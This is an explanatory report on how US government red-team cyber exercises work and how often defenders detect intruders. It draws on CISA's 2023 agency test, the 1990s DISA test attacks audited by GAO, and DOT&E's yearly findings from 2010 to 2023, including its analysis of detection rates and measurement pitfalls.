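# How often defenders detect and stop red teams in US government cyber exercises

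## What are government cyber red-team exercises?

In a cyber red-team exercise, an officially authorized group, the red team, attacks a computer network using the methods of a real adversary. The defenders, the staff who monitor and protect the network, continue their ordinary work, and in many tests nobody tells them that an attack is under way. The US government tests its military networks, weapon systems and civilian agencies this way, as well as infrastructure outside the government when the owners request it.

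Other checks of a network's security are cheaper and far more common. An auditor can count missing software updates, and a scanner can list machines with known flaws, but neither shows what happens after somebody gets in. A red team that finds a flaw uses it and continues toward a goal, such as control of every account on the network. The exercise therefore also tests whether the defenders notice, how soon, and how they respond. The US Department of Defense (DoD) gives its own red teams two tasks in its current rulebook (DoD, 2024). They must imitate what a potential adversary could do against a chosen military mission and show how that would harm the mission.

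### One exercise from start to finish

In early 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, began a test of a large civilian agency. The test lasted about eight months. CISA has not named the agency, but it later published a detailed account of the test.

CISA did not need the agency's consent, because federal law lets it look for threats and vulnerabilities in federal systems with or without telling the agency concerned. Military red teams need several permissions under DoD rules. The National Security Agency certifies that a team can imitate an adversary without undue risk to the network. US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations in cyberspace, then accredits the team to work across the department's networks. An official responsible for the network must still approve access for each event. Cyber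 Command also issues standing ground rules for all teams, and each mission has its own rules of engagement as well.

A few people inside the tested organisation, called trusted agents, have to know about the test. They help to plan and coordinate it, and they keep it secret. In military tests they sign a non-disclosure agreement, and without authorisation they may not reveal when an operation starts or ends, or which internet addresses, user names, targets or techniques the red team is using. Defenders who knew when an attack was coming would watch more closely than usual, so the test would not measure their ordinary vigilance.

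CISA's team first attacked the agency's internet-facing machines, as an outside attacker would. One web server had not been patched against a publicly known flaw, and the team used it to run its own software on a second server behind it. The team promptly told the trusted agents about the unpatched machine, but the agency took more than two weeks to apply the fix. From this foothold the team took over the whole part of the network that ran Solaris, an operating system for servers, but it had no passwords to get into the part that ran Windows. So it also sent fraudulent emails containing a hidden program to employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one of them set it off. The team then found a file on a shared drive, left behind by a former employee, that contained the passwords of several powerful accounts in plain text.

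Security staff call this spread from the first compromised machine to others "lateral movement". By the end, the team controlled the agency's Windows domain, the system that manages accounts and access on all its Windows machines, and had a foothold on a machine at another federal organisation.

The defenders have no script. They do their normal job of reading alerts, investigating anything odd, deciding whether it is hostile and cutting off the intruder. CISA's team made this somewhat easier than a spy would. It left the system logs intact so that the defenders could reconstruct the break-in, and after reaching its first objectives it switched to a wider and often cruder set of tools to attract attention. Among other things, the team wanted to measure dwell time, which is how long an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects the intrusion.

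Defenders who find a strange program on a server need to know whether it belongs to the red team. They find out through a process called deconfliction, in which their organisation sends the details to people who know what the red team has been doing, and those people say whether the activity is the red team's. If it isn't, a real intruder may be in the network. CISA, for example, found that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw its own red team had used to get in. Military red teams report their activity to the headquarters that directs the defence of the Defense Department's networks, and Cyber Command keeps track of all the teams.

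A deconfliction request about something the red team did is also evidence of detection, because it shows that somebody saw the activity and suspected an attack. A lack of requests is weaker evidence that nobody noticed, because people may investigate without telling anyone. Five months into CISA's test, the agency being tested had sent no requests and did not appear to be investigating, but some of its system administrators had spent weeks looking into the odd traffic without the security team's knowledge.

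At that point the red team told the agency's security operations centre, which monitors the network, what it had been doing. The two teams worked together for the next three months and met weekly. The red team withheld the names of its files and servers so that the agency's staff had to develop ways of finding them, and it helped the staff separate its traces from unexplained activity.

A military test ends more formally. The red team reports the vulnerabilities it found, how it exploited them and how this affected the mission, and the tested organisation draws up a plan for how and when to fix them. DoD also requires the organisation to reset its network for the next test by destroying technical notes that list the red team's addresses and signatures and unblocking those addresses. Otherwise, the defenders would learn to recognise the red team rather than an attacker. But in March 2020 the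 department's inspector general found that DoD followed up red-team findings haphazardly, according to the news site HSToday. The current rulebook cites that audit in describing the gaps it is meant to close.

### The three tiers of military defenders

Most of the public evidence about military defenders comes from the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which tests weapons and networks independently of the people who build and run them. DOT&E divides the defenders into three tiers, which it describes in *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)*, a chapter of its annual report for fiscal 2013. Tier 3 is the local staff who look after the network of one headquarters or base. Tier 2 consists of service providers, such as the cyber commands of the armed services, which defend many networks from a regional or central site. Tier 1 is department-wide,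 and Cyber Command is the main example.

The department has long set entry requirements for the service providers in the middle tier. It had a manual for certifying and accrediting them from 2003, until DoD's *Cybersecurity Activities Support Procedures* (2023) replaced it.

Local staff mostly do preventive work, such as installing updates, correcting settings and keeping the network in line with the rules. The tiers above them do most of the detection and response, and by 2013 DOT&E judged that those tiers performed the majority of the key defensive activities. If a test includes only the local tier and the red team goes unnoticed, the result reflects badly on the local staff but doesn't show whether the service provider would have noticed the intrusion.

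Such tests were once common. Budget cuts shrank or cancelled many exercises in fiscal 2013, and the test office completed 12 of its 16 planned assessments, most of them at smaller venues and often with the lowest tier alone. The office treated the absence of the upper tiers as a problem in its own right, not as an excuse for the defenders, because nobody could say how well the service providers guarded against attacks or recognised them. In fiscal 2014, Tier 2 took part in half of the exercises the office assessed, according to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for that year.

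A command can also call in Cyber Protection Teams to help defend its networks. These teams make up 68 of the 133 in a force that Cyber Command set up in 2013. They take part in some exercises but not others.

### The main kinds of test

The longest public series comes from the exercises of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region such as the Pacific or for a function such as transport. In the appropriations bill for fiscal 2003 Congress directed the commands and the armed services to hold realistic evaluations of their information security during major exercises, and it made the Pentagon test office responsible for oversight and a yearly account of progress. The calendar in DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises*, from fiscal 2004, runs as follows:

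- About nine months before the exercise the red team starts work, if the command has agreed to a full test.
- About six months before, a "blue team" openly checks the network for vulnerabilities and tells the command what it found. A "green team" helps to fix them.
- During the exercise the red team attacks according to a scenario that the planners have fitted into the military one.
- Afterwards the testers give quick feedback, support the after-action review, write their reports and plan the next round.

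A command that goes through all this has had months of warning and free help, even if its defenders do not know the day or method of attack. The red team also works within limits. In the role that DoD calls "aggressor", it works closely with the staff who control the exercise, at a pace that suits the people in training. In the "assessor" role, it works on a live network, and only the trusted agents know what it is doing. The two roles test defenders' vigilance quite differently, and published summaries do not always make clear which one produced a given result.

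The assessment program is small by military standards. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* reports that the test office provided for 45 assessments in fiscal 2021. According to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2020, a large exercise cost between $8 million and $18 million to plan and run, and the cyber assessment generally cost between $400,000 and $800,000.

At first, commanders did not want much hostile activity on networks they needed for training. In February 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Michael Mullen, ordered the commands to include realistic cyber conditions in their major exercises and to assess, within three years, whether they could carry out their critical missions under cyber attack. The order had limited effect. According to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2016, exercise planners came to expect red teams, but the commands did not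 see cyber defence as something to train for and tightly restricted the attacks. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta repeated the order in 2012, just before the budget cuts eliminated many of the exercises. In 2013 DOT&E still found that the commands had met few of the order's milestones, and the Joint Staff planned to let it expire in February 2014 and replace it with a standing instruction. Restrictions on what red teams may do have since eased but not disappeared. By fiscal 2023 many commands were making their exercises more realistic, and DOT&E singled out Indo-Pacific Command for turning training exercises into rehearsals of actual missions.

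Yearly exercises also fail to reflect that foreign intelligence services can attack at any time. In 2013 the test office and Pacific Command agreed that testing once a year was not enough. This led to the persistent cyber opposing force, in which existing certified red teams operate against a command's networks all year, under ground rules the command has signed in advance. They can scout slowly and stay quiet for long periods, as a state's hackers would. This also makes better use of red-team operators, who were in short supply because private companies kept hiring them away. Strategic Command, Cyber Command and Pacific Command approved the first ground rules in fiscal 2014, and by fiscal 2020 an Army office, the Threat Systems Management Office, was running such operations at six combatant commands. According to DOT&E, the persistent teams found serious vulnerabilities that more than a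 decade of short exercises had missed. Finding few problems in a two-week exercise therefore doesn't prove that a network is secure.

Weapon systems go through a separate process before the armed services field them widely. The test office, DOT&E, first issued guidance on testing their cybersecurity in 2009, and its procedures have called for two steps since August 2014. In the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers work with the programme's managers to find weaknesses so that the managers can fix them. In the adversarial assessment, a red team attacks while a military unit carries out its missions with the system. Only the adversarial assessment can show much about detection, and the defenders may include a ship's crew or radar operators as well as a network security team.

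On the civilian side, CISA runs no-notice tests that it calls SILENTSHIELD assessments, such as the one in 2023. It also tests organisations that ask for it, including operators of critical infrastructure. At least the leaders of these organisations know that a red team is coming, and organisations that volunteer may not be typical of their sector.

Inspectors general, the independent auditors inside federal departments, may include a penetration test in an audit, in which their own staff or a contractor tries to break into a defined set of systems. These tests are narrower than red-team operations and usually shorter, and they aim more to find exploitable weaknesses than to imitate a particular adversary. The auditors can still record whether the department noticed the test.

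### What the public gets to see

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, must by law report to Congress every year, and its *Annual Reports* page has public editions from fiscal 2000 onward. The latest, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), came out in March 2026 and uses the name Department of War for what earlier editions call the Department of Defense. The public chapters on cyber assessments contain trends, a few examples and lists of the exercises. Most of the detail is in classified reports, such as the office's July 2016 report on cybersecurity, so outsiders can often learn that red teams got into a command's networks but not which defences failed or when anyone noticed.

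For selected tests, CISA publishes an advisory that describes the attack in technical detail but does not name the organisation. Inspectors general publish audit reports, sometimes with passages blacked out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, can examine classified test results and publish an unclassified summary of its findings.

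## How is defenders' detection measured?

Testers use "detection" for several events. A computer may log what an intruder does, security software may flag it, or a person may realise that somebody has broken in. The same test can produce a high or a low detection rate depending on which of these the testers count. The rate also depends on whether they calculate it as a share of all the attacks the red team tried, only the attacks that succeeded, or all exercises.

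### From a log entry to a response

Five stages lie between an intruder's action and any trouble for the intruder, and the process can stop at any of them:

1. A computer or network device records the activity in a log.
2. Security software, or an observant user, raises an alert.
3. A defender recognises that the activity is hostile.
4. The defender reports it to whoever is responsible for handling attacks.
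5. Somebody begins to respond, for example by disconnecting a machine or disabling an account.

Detection in the strict sense comes at the third stage. A log entry that nobody reads can only help a later investigation, and an alert that an analyst dismisses as a fault doesn't hinder the intruder. In CISA's 2023 test, the logs were intact, but after five months the tested agency had not sent a single deconfliction request.

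Testers assess the early stages of detection separately under the Pentagon test office's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (DOT&E, 2014). They check whether a system's audit records contain enough to establish the nature, time, source and outcome of a malicious event. They also check whether anyone reviews those records promptly and passes the findings to the defenders, so a system can pass the first check and fail the second.

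A different Pentagon office, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, oversees testing while a system is still in development. Its *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* divides the later stages more finely, treating detecting an anomaly, determining its cause, reporting it, mitigating it and recovering from it as separate abilities. A report of an anomaly may go to software instead of a person, so in some systems a machine may carry out stages that used to need an analyst.

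The definition of detection can also include speed. *Developing the Information Warfare Defense* (Ayers, 1995) is a briefing by a manager at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) on the agency's plans to defend the shared military computing and communications it runs. It defines detection as noticing attacks quickly enough for operators to react. By that standard, a defender who works out what happened only after the intruder has left has not detected the attack.

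A real break-in from the same period went through all the stages. In March and April 1994, two hackers got into the computers of Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research centre in New York State, more than 150 times. The Air Force did not know about it for at least three days, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1996), an audit of attacks on Defense Department computers. Then a systems administrator noticed an unauthorised file on her machine, as GAO told a Senate subcommittee. Laboratory officials established that they were under attack and phoned the Air Force's information warfare centre and its investigators, who regained control of the network. Before removing the hackers, they confined them to an isolated part of the network and watched what they did. Anyone measuring the response would have to decide whether it began with the phone call, the confinement or the removal.

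### Time to detect, time to respond and dwell time

Time to detect is measured from an intruder's action to the moment a defender recognises it as hostile. Time to respond is measured from that moment to the first action against the intruder. Dwell time is measured from the intruder's first entry to detection, however many steps came in between.

These times can differ widely within one intrusion. Suppose an intruder gets in on Monday morning and steals an administrator's password on Thursday morning, and a defender spots the theft an hour later. The time to detect the theft is one hour, but the dwell time is three days and an hour. If the defender then needs until Friday to get permission to shut down the account, the time to respond is a day, and the intruder can keep working until then.

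Detection is easier to measure in a red-team test than in a real attack because the red team knows exactly when it got in. Investigators of a real break-in have to work out the date from whatever traces remain, and often they can give only a minimum time before detection, as the Air Force did at Rome Laboratory.

An average time to detect is close to meaningless unless the testers also publish the share of intrusions that the defenders missed. In a two-week test with ten intrusions, for example, the defenders might notice one after an hour and another after three hours, but miss the other eight. If the testers average only the detections, the time to detect is two hours, although most of the intrusions ran until the test ended.

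### What Pentagon testers have to record

The 2014 procedures contain a list of the minimum data that testers must collect when a red team attacks a new weapon or information system. DOT&E asks for:

- each of the red team's actions, with its starting point, technique, target, purpose, difficulty and duration, and whether it succeeded
- how long the defenders took to detect each intrusion, each gain in privileges and each exploitation, and what tipped them off, such as an alert from intrusion-detection software
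- how long they took to mitigate each one they detected, who responded (a user, a system administrator or a cyber defender) and what that person did
- how long it took to restore the unit's ability to carry out its mission each time the attack reduced it
- how much the attack harmed the mission, in the measures already used for that system or, failing that, in the judgement of independent experts

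The list records each action separately, so someone with the full data could calculate a detection rate for every kind of attack. The difficulty grade is especially useful for this. On the test office's scale, a person with no formal training could carry out a "low" technique, while a "high" one takes the training and resources of something like a nation state. Defenders who catch nine out of ten low-difficulty attacks and none out of ten high-difficulty ones have an overall detection rate of 45%, which poorly describes how they would do against either kind of attacker.

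The list is less precise about the last two stages, because it gives reporting as an example of a response, alongside containment and quarantine. A defender who phones a headquarters about an intruder therefore counts in the data as having responded, even if the intruder carries on undisturbed. Judging whether the defenders stopped the attack requires knowing what kind of response they made as well as how fast they made it.

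Testers must also record every "white card", a simulated event they add to the test. They may use one when a system is too fragile or too important to attack, or when the red team can't get in but the testers still want to see how people would react. A white card can show how people react to a break-in, but not whether the defenders would have noticed it. DOT&E wants testers to use white cards only when necessary.

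In April 2018, DOT&E replaced these instructions with its *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2018), which brought in material from several other documents, including the military's manual for certifying red teams and a Joint Staff guide on how weapons should survive cyber attack. The stated purpose of the tests is to find out whether a system lets its operators carry out critical missions under expected conditions. A month later, DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OTE Guidance* (2018) listed the people and things that belong to those conditions, including most of the people who might notice an attack, such as the network defenders, the system administrators and the help desk.

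### The 38,000 test attacks

The one large public set of numbers on detection is much older and contains no times at all. In 1992 DISA began attacking the Defense Department's own computers over the internet to see how well the services and agencies protected them. By the time GAO audited the department in 1995 and 1996, DISA had carried out 38,000 of these attacks. GAO published the results in May 1996, and they shrink at every stage:

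| Stage | Attacks | Share of previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISA attacked a system | 38,000 | | 100% |
| The attack succeeded | about 24,700 | 65% | 65% |
| The target organisation detected it | 988 | 4% | 2.6% |
| The organisation reported it to DISA | 267 | 27% | 0.7% |

The organisations did not detect about 23,700 successful attacks, and they detected another 721 but did not report them. Multiplying the rates of success, detection and reporting (0.65 × 0.04 × 0.27) gives about 0.007, so roughly one attempt in 142 succeeded and was reported.

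According to Ayers, DISA's red-team tests used only hacker tools from the internet and only known vulnerabilities, all of which DISA had already warned the department about. A spy with private tools would presumably have been harder to notice, so in this respect the 4% figure may overstate defenders' ability to detect attacks.

Other features of the tests make it hard to tell whether the reported detection rate is too high or too low. DISA tested installations only at their request, and those that asked may have been more careful than average, or more worried. By March 1996 the military's testers had covered less than 1% of the department's systems, and had tested some of those several times. GAO reported the number of attacks but not the number of organisations tested, so a few big sites with no monitoring could account for a large share of the undetected attacks.

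The 988 detections also cover only successful attacks. Defenders may well have noticed some of the 13,300 that failed, and noticing a failed attack is useful too, because the attacker may try again another way.

The last row of the table is the weakest measure of the defenders' ability. GAO described the 267 reports as an "active defensive response", but the count would include an administrator who only reported an attack and leave out one who blocked an attack without reporting it. When the 27% was measured, the department had no rule requiring anyone to report an attack. In an Air Force survey that GAO cited, 325 of 709 system administrators did not know the procedures for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made reporting compulsory in August 1997, according to GAO's follow-up record on its recommendations.

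### One in 92, one in 150 or one in 500

GAO used the most quoted number from the audit, "1 in 150", in two incompatible ways. In the summary, it is the share of all attacks that somebody detected and reported, which is close to the 1 in 142 that follows from the table. In the data chapter, it is the share of *successful* attacks that drew a response, but 267 reports out of 24,700 successes is about 1 in 92. The summary is correct, and GAO used the wrong denominator in the chapter.

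GAO's online abstract of the same audit gives a third version, in which defenders detect and report only 1 attack in 500. This figure probably comes from the December 1995 DISA briefing, where Ayers showed a slide that read "Only 1 in 500 Incidents Reported". On that slide, an incident meant any actual or threatened attack on a system or intrusion into it. That category is far broader than test attacks, and nobody can count such incidents directly.

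The difference is important because DISA used its tests to estimate how often real hackers attacked the department. Installations officially reported 559 attacks in 1995, and DISA scaled up the reports to account for unreported attacks, estimating as many as 250,000 a year. After reading the audit, Smith (1996) pointed out in a message to an internet mailing list, *Re: CIA Fears UmpTeen InfoNukes*, that 559 reports at 1 in 150 come to fewer than 84,000 attacks, and could not see where the extra factor of three came from. A rate of 1 in 500 would explain it, since about 500 reports multiplied by 500 is 250,000. With either rate, the estimate assumes that defenders notice and report real hackers as often as they notice and report DISA's testers.

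The Associated Press (AP) applied the 65% success rate from the tests to the estimated 250,000 real attacks and reported that hackers had got into Pentagon computers 162,500 times in a year. GAO's wording had encouraged this, because it said that attacks succeed 65% of the time without making clear in that sentence that the attackers were DISA's own staff. An estimate based on defenders' reports is less than a third of AP's number. If defenders report 1 in 92 successful attacks, and all 559 reports concerned successful attacks, about 52,000 attacks succeeded.

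People also disagree on what counts as an attack. GAO told the Senate subcommittee that many attacks are only attempts to gather information, and that Wright-Patterson Air Force Base received 3,000 to 4,000 attempts to access information each month. That is 36,000 to 48,000 a year at one base, at least a seventh of the 250,000 attacks DISA estimated for the entire department. GAO's web summary of this testimony gives DISA's figure as 250,000 computer systems attacked, rather than 250,000 attacks.

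The 4% figure is the most useful of these for judging detection because it comes from a direct count and has a clear meaning. Target organisations noticed 1 in 25 of the attacks in which DISA got in.

### Why the Air Force did better

The Air Force ran similar tests on its own systems and found that its defenders noticed and reacted to attacks more often than DISA's data showed. GAO published no Air Force percentage, so the size of the gap is unknown. Defence officials generally agreed that the Air Force did better because its computer emergency response team was bigger and more experienced than those of the other services. The Air Force team dated from 1993. The Navy set up its team in 1995 and got 3 of the 30 posts it asked for, and the Army's team began work in 1996.

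The Air Force also had more equipment for the first two stages, recording and alerting. It had installed automated monitoring tools at 36 of its 108 installations, which it selected based on the sensitivity of their information, their known weaknesses and past hacker activity. The tools picked out unusual events, such as connections from internet addresses whose users had no obvious reason to contact a military computer. Staff at the base examined the results, and a second group at a centre in San Antonio examined them again and could catch what the first had missed. The Army and Navy had similar devices in only a few places.

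Air Force officials called the tools extremely useful but said they worked with only some operating systems and automatically analysed the day's data only once a night. An intruder who arrived in the morning could have most of a day before the system produced anything for an analyst to read. Defenders using these tools could have a respectable detection rate and still be too slow to stop a theft that takes an hour.

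### Single attacks and whole campaigns

A 4% detection rate for single attacks understates the risk to an intruder whose goal is deep inside a network. The intruder may have to break into one machine after another, steal passwords, and explore and copy files, and each step gives defenders another chance to notice.

Suppose a campaign takes 50 steps and each has a 4% chance of detection, independently of all the others. The chance that the defenders miss any one step is 0.96. The chance that they miss all 50 is 0.96 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.13. So the chance that they notice at least one step is

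1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

Defenders who detect 4% of attacks would then detect 87% of campaigns. A tester could correctly report either number for the same defenders in the same test.

The 87% chance of detection covers the whole 50-step campaign, so defenders may notice the intruder late. The chance passes one half only at the 17th step, by which time the intruder may already have achieved his goal. Defenders may also fail to report what they detect. If they report only 27% of detections, as in DISA's tests, the chance that a 50-step campaign leads to at least one report is about 42%.

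The bigger problem is the assumption that the chance of detecting each step of a campaign is independent of the others. The steps take place on the same network, monitored by the same people and software, so whatever hides one step will often hide the next. DOT&E later found that defenders relied mainly on tools that look for known signatures of malicious programs, while red teams mostly got access by misusing software already on the network. If the tools can't detect that kind of misuse, they will miss it however many times it is repeated.

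*Directive will help shore up security, experts say* (1998), in the trade publication Route Fifty, misreported the finding that organisations had detected 4% of successful attacks as a finding that only 4% of networks had detected the attacks. In the extreme case where 1 network in 25 caught everything and the other 24 caught nothing, the detection rate would be 4% both per attack and per campaign, however many steps the intruder took.

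Reality probably lies in between. If half the networks had no monitoring and the other half caught 8% of steps, the average would still be 4%, but defenders would notice about 49% of 50-step campaigns. If a fifth of the networks caught 20% of steps and the rest caught none, defenders would notice about 20% of campaigns. Any such variation between networks lowers the result below 87%. The Air Force had monitoring tools at a third of its bases and a better record, which suggests that detection varied widely across military networks in the 1990s.

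Intruders can also make their later steps harder to see than the first. GAO described a group of Dutch hackers who broke into computers at 34 Defense sites in 1990 and 1991 and altered the system logs to remove traces of their activity. Some dependence between steps helps defenders, because an analyst who would ignore one strange login may become suspicious after ten. The DISA data don't show which effect is stronger, because they count attacks over the internet, most of which were presumably attempts to get in. The chance of noticing an intruder who is already inside and moving around may be quite different.

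Defenders can also notice one step of a campaign without noticing the rest. Air Force officials told GAO that administrators who found an intrusion often lacked the time and money to investigate it, so they patched the machine, restored service and hoped for the best. If the intruder had already moved to a second machine, the campaign could continue even though the administrator had detected an attack.

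## How often did defenders notice intrusions in military exercises?

Eligible Receiver 97 is the best-known early test of whether the US military would notice an attack on its networks. In June 1997, a National Security Agency red team attacked Defense Department networks for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, using freely available hacking tools and without warning the defenders. People remember the exercise for how far the team got rather than for any count of intrusions the defenders noticed, and a single exercise could not show a trend.

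For a trend one needs the yearly exercise assessments that the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, oversees. The table gives its findings for fiscal 2010 to 2023. (A US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.)

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Attackers the red teams imitated | Did defenders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21 | below a nation state | detection "remained poor" |
| 2011 | 23 | mostly low and middle level | detection rates "remained low" |
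| 2012 | 20 | mostly low and middle level | detection rates "remained low" |
| 2013 | 12 | — | mostly not tested |
| 2014 | 15 or 16 | beginner or intermediate | local defenders began detection and response in over half of assessments |
| 2015 | 13 | behind the best state attackers | "low detection rates" |
| 2016 | 12 | mostly moderate or below | red teams routinely undetected for extended periods |
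| 2017 | 12 | short of an advanced attacker | detection likelier than in 2014, but red teams often moved around undetected |
| 2018 | 54 events | short of an advanced attacker | detection improved over fiscal 2014–2017 |
| 2019 | 44 | mostly moderate or below | very few cases of rapid detection and effective response |
| 2020 | 33 | short of the most advanced | — |
| 2021 | 45 | rarely advanced | intruders' movement inside networks hard to detect |
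| 2022 | 49 | mostly well below advanced | better defences against low- and middle-level attackers |
| 2023 | 9 commands, 4 services | more advanced in selected events | several commands better at rapid detection |

DOT&E described detection almost entirely in words. The closest it came to a rate was "over half" for fiscal 2014, which is a share of assessments, not of intrusions. Its labels for attackers also changed from low, middle and high to beginner, intermediate and advanced, and later to limited and moderate, so the third column does not use a single scale.

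### Low detection, 2010 to 2013

In fiscal 2010 DOT&E judged that defenders were still poor at detecting and reacting to intrusions. Red teams were finding it harder to get in, and in several cases the defenders' preparations ruled out particular attacks. But given enough time, the teams usually got in. Early evidence suggested, however, that defenders had detected more intrusions since the military began installing the Host-Based Security System, software that monitors individual computers.

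A year later, DOT&E credited the new software with many local improvements in detection, but most of the installations it looked at had incorrect or ineffective settings. Across the 23 assessments of fiscal 2011, defenders still detected few intrusions and had only a minimal ability to notice what the red teams then did with the data. In most of them, the red teams copied large amounts of operationally important data out of the networks.

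Defenders apparently noticed the steps after a break-in even less often than the break-in itself. This makes it less likely that a low detection rate for single attacks adds up to a high one over a long campaign.

For fiscal 2012, DOT&E's *Information Assurance and Interoperability* described detection in nearly the same sentence as the year before. The detection rate could still have changed substantially. If defenders had gone from catching 5% of intrusions to catching 10%, the rate would have doubled, but both figures would still count as low.

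Some staff in the 2012 exercises noticed the effects of an attack without recognising the attack, which is not detection in the strict sense. About a quarter of the red teams' activities disrupted the networks directly. When the teams imitated more capable attackers, staff often blamed the effects on maintenance problems, slow systems or the artificial conditions of the exercise, and some ignored them or did not report them. Staff also found deconfliction slow and cumbersome and skipped it in several cases, so a count of deconfliction requests would have missed some detections.

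In fiscal 2013, red teams consistently got in, but there is almost no information on how often defenders noticed them. Most of the assessments left out the upper tiers of defenders, so DOT&E concentrated on preventive work, such as patching and compliance with standards, rather than on detection.

### Detection in over half of the assessments

The results for fiscal 2014 look much better. DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity* reports that some defenders found intrusions by reviewing logs of network and sensor activity. In over half of the assessments, local defenders began the detection and response themselves and coordinated with the regional tier. DOT&E gave the number of assessments as 16 in one place and 15 in another, so "over half" means at least eight or nine.

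An assessment can include many intrusions, however, and defenders who notice one of them may miss the rest. Suppose a red team makes ten intrusions in every exercise, and defenders have a 6.7% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The chance that they miss all ten is

0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

They would then notice something in half of the exercises while missing more than nine intrusions out of ten. Ten intrusions per exercise is only an illustration, because DOT&E did not publish the number, but it shows that the 2014 finding is compatible with the "low" rates of earlier years. DOT&E also described the defenders' performance against dedicated attacks as generally poor, even though the red teams had imitated only beginner and intermediate attackers.

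The best result of the year came from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies for the whole military. During the exercise Turbo Challenge 14, its defenders quickly detected a red team acting as an intermediate-level attacker and kept it from affecting the command's missions. DOT&E called this one of the few times a combatant command had done this. The defenders used automated scripts to review network logs consistently, and they had effective procedures for reporting and handling incidents. By then, defenders apparently noticed something at some point in an exercise fairly often, but they rarely noticed it in time to stop the attack.

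In fiscal 2015, DOT&E assessed eight combatant command exercises, two exercises of the armed services and three operational sites. *FY15 Cybersecurity* concluded that defenders were still detecting red-team activity at low rates, but it also gave examples of attacks that people noticed. In one exercise, an operator saw an unusual change on a display of the military situation and reported it while correcting the errors. The report alerted the network defenders, who thwarted the attack. Elsewhere, a local team searching the logs for intruders, with help from a Cyber Protection Team, found the red team on the network.

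The operator was not a network defender, so a tester who recorded only what the security staff noticed first would have missed the start of that detection. The red teams had almost no break between events that year, and they struggled to deliver complete data and reports. DOT&E did not publish how much was missing, or whether the teams were more likely to leave out actions that defenders had noticed or actions they had missed.

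DOT&E listed ten exercise assessments and two longer campaigns for fiscal 2016. Red teams that imitated adversaries of moderate or lower capability routinely got into military networks and stayed there undetected for long periods. However, the networks had become better at keeping out the least capable attackers, and in several instances Cyber Protection Teams working with hunt teams did well at detecting red-team intrusions.

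DOT&E did not say how many days those periods lasted. In a one- or two-week exercise, a red team cannot stay hidden for longer than the exercise itself unless it got in beforehand. The persistent red teams at Pacific Command and Northern Command could stay hidden for months. "Extended" could therefore mean quite different lengths of time at different commands.

### The study of fiscal 2014 to 2017

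In *FY17 Cybersecurity*, DOT&E reported a clear improvement for the first time. Defenders had become more likely to detect red teams over the three years starting in fiscal 2014, and they were catching attacks that used to go unnoticed. A year later, DOT&E described an analysis of exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2017 that also showed defenders were increasingly able to detect red-team activity.

These are the strongest public statements that detection improved, because DOT&E compared results across several years instead of giving an impression of one. The second analysis includes the years covered by the first, so the two are not independent. Both are consistent with the low detection rates of 2015 and the long undetected stays of 2016, since a detection rate can rise and still be low. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E reported that detection had improved and also that red teams, once inside, could frequently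 move around undetected.

The four-year analysis is in a classified report, so the public does not know how much detection improved, from what starting point, or whether DOT&E counted individual actions, intrusions or whole exercises. The unit affects how strong the evidence is, because DOT&E carried out only 52 or 53 assessments in those four years, about 13 a year. If, for example, it counted exercises and defenders noticed the red team in 6 of 13 one year and 9 of 13 a few years later, the rise from 46% to 69% could easily be luck.

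If DOT&E counted hundreds of separate red-team actions, the result would be more reliable, but less reliable than one based on hundreds of independent tests.

Detection did not improve equally for every kind of attack. Once inside a network, red teams preferred to use tools that were already there, such as the programs administrators use to manage the operating system. When they had to bring in unauthorised tools, defenders detected them at much higher rates. Red teams also favoured stolen passwords, which DOT&E noted carried less risk of detection than other hacking techniques.

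Network size also made a large difference. Defenders of small headquarters networks, with a few hundred users, were more likely to succeed against a realistic red team than defenders of large ones. The small networks that held out typically had at least one defender for every few hundred accounts. Red teams found it easy to operate undetected on large networks such as the Air Force's, which had about 800,000 users. To have one defender for every 300 accounts, the Air Force would need about 2,700.

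In 2016 DOT&E noted that most of the fielded systems it examined during exercises were command-and-control systems at headquarters. If defenders do best on small headquarters networks, the exercises probably overstate how often the military would notice an intruder on its larger networks.

### After 2017

The number of assessments rose from 12 in fiscal 2017 to 54 in fiscal 2018, but much of the increase seems to come from counting separate events instead of whole campaigns. The 54 include eight events on solutions to known problems, four cooperative checks for vulnerabilities and one assessment of how a command chose targets for its own cyber attacks. None of these would show whether defenders notice a hidden intruder. The closest equivalents to the earlier exercise assessments are 29 events in which red teams tried to affect missions, plus seven cyber operations.

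The totals are inconsistent in other years too. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* lists 38 events and six persistent operations, for a total of 44, but its *FY20 Cybersecurity* gives the previous year's total as 46.

DOT&E's main finding for fiscal 2019 was that defenders very seldom detected a penetration or disruption quickly and responded effectively. It called this consistent with its reports from earlier years. This standard is much stricter than the one in the 2014–2017 study, which found improvement. Defenders who noticed an intruder after a week would fail it, and so would defenders who noticed at once but responded badly. Detection in general may therefore have been improving even though rapid detection with an effective response stayed rare.

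Some detections may also have come too late for the testers to record. DOT&E said it saw few recoveries from attacks partly because detection and recovery, where they happened at all, took longer than the exercise or test. If a defender would have found the red team in the third week of a two-week exercise, the testers would record a miss. In this respect, short exercises understate how many intrusions defenders would eventually notice, but not how many they would notice quickly.

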